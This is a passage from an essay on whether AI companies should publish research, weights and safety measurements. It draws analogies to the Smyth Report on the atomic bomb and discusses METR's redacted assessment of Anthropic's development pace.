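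Competitors learned they could get close to the frontier with less computing than they had assumed. Nesov halved an earlier estimate of the computing behind one group of Claude models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. In China, where American export controls make chips scarce, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) analyzed the disclosure within hours and picked out three unreleased models on Anthropic's charts.

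The 10²⁶ figure shows that the result is possible, and the emphasis on algorithms is a strong hint about how to achieve it, though Kaplan added that computing is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A competitor couldn't learn from either which algorithms to use. Chinese developers short of chips already had good reason to look for efficient methods, so the statement probably changed their confidence more than their plans. The information about the legal threshold was more useful to lawmakers, who could act on it without knowing Anthropic's algorithms.

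### Where the analogy breaks down

Even with the Smyth Report, the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, whereas releasing an AI model's weights gives away the finished product. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up about 671 gigabytes, which anyone can copy or run on a single powerful server. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites two experts who see nothing in nuclear weapons comparable to releasing a powerful general-purpose model to the public. A technical paper without weights is much more like Smyth's book, because its readers still need chips, data and skilled engineers.

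Smyth also published once, and Tolman could check the whole text first. AI companies publish constantly, in several countries, and no single official can review everything. Rivals can also combine what different companies disclose. The OpenAI and Anthropic curves support each other, much as Smyth's book and the spies' reports did, so a company that considers each fact separately will underestimate what its rivals can learn.

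AI may also shorten the time between learning that something is possible and doing it. The Soviet diffusion plant took years to run properly, even though its designers knew that the method worked. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas. Tao was writing about mathematics, and training a large model still takes months of computing, but withholding the details will do less to slow others down as AI does more of the engineering.

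A company's motives are also harder to judge than Groves's. He had no commercial rivals, whereas an AI company that withholds a method for safety reasons protects its profits too. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a 2016 email that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes".

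### The case for disclosure

The public cannot oversee work it does not know about, and Americans got the Smyth Report only after their government had built and used two kinds of bomb. Disclosure about AI can come early enough to affect what companies build. Bengio and Stix (2025) call companies' often private internal development a serious threat to society in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*. Anthropic reported how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Legislators considering a slowdown need such figures, which give competitors little help.

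Private reporting to governments only partly substitutes for publication. LawAI notes that California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but says it is far from clear whether these laws covered a recent breach at Hugging Face. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favor private disclosure, which cannot create the same trust as public disclosure.

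Safety research is a stronger reason to publish about AI than it was about the bomb. A published method for monitoring AI models can protect every company that adopts it, whereas a reactor design gave nobody a defense against a nuclear attack. Outside researchers can also study released weights and look for faults that the developer missed.

Credit matters too, as it did when Groves asked Smyth to name more people. AI researchers who feel overlooked can move to a rival company and take what they know with them, so an employer that lets them publish harmless work may find it easier to keep the rest secret.

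Arthur Kantrowitz went further in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, arguing that open societies develop better technology than secretive rivals in the long run. *thoughts on the weapon of openness* summarizes his view that the disadvantages of secrecy eventually outweigh its benefits. The Soviet bomb fits his argument poorly, because one of the most secretive governments in the world built it quickly, partly with information it took from a more open one.

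### The case for restraint

A company cannot take back what it has published. If it discovers a dangerous ability in a model that runs only on its own servers, it can restrict access or withdraw the model. Once it has released the weights, people can keep their copies and train the safeguards out of them.

Restraint in publishing can also give a leading developer more time to test a model before releasing it. A developer that is six months ahead can use some of that time for testing. If it publishes its methods and the lead shrinks to one month, the same tests could let a rival overtake it. But Bostrom suggested that information might leak faster as the gap between rivals grows, in which case a leader that rushed ahead would mostly speed up both sides.

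Companies should also be careful not to assume that their rivals already know what they plan to publish. The Soviet Union already had much of what Smyth published, but Truman could not have counted on that. A method that three leading companies have found independently may still be new to hundreds of others. Some of those would use it for medicine or software, and a few might use it for attacks.

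How strongly these arguments apply depends on the kind of information. Measurements of how fast AI is advancing and how well companies control it are valuable for oversight and reveal little about how to build it. Training recipes help competitors much more directly, although they also help outside scientists. Developers should be most cautious about releasing the weights of dangerous models, because anyone who has the weights can use the model with little further work.

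Some companies now let outsiders examine secret evidence and publish what they conclude from it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The public learned its main finding, which was that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

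METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers knew where evidence was missing. Smyth gave his readers only a general warning. METR also found some of the deletions hard to describe without revealing what they protected. Bradbury had the same difficulty with the Pennsylvania physicists' passage on implosion.
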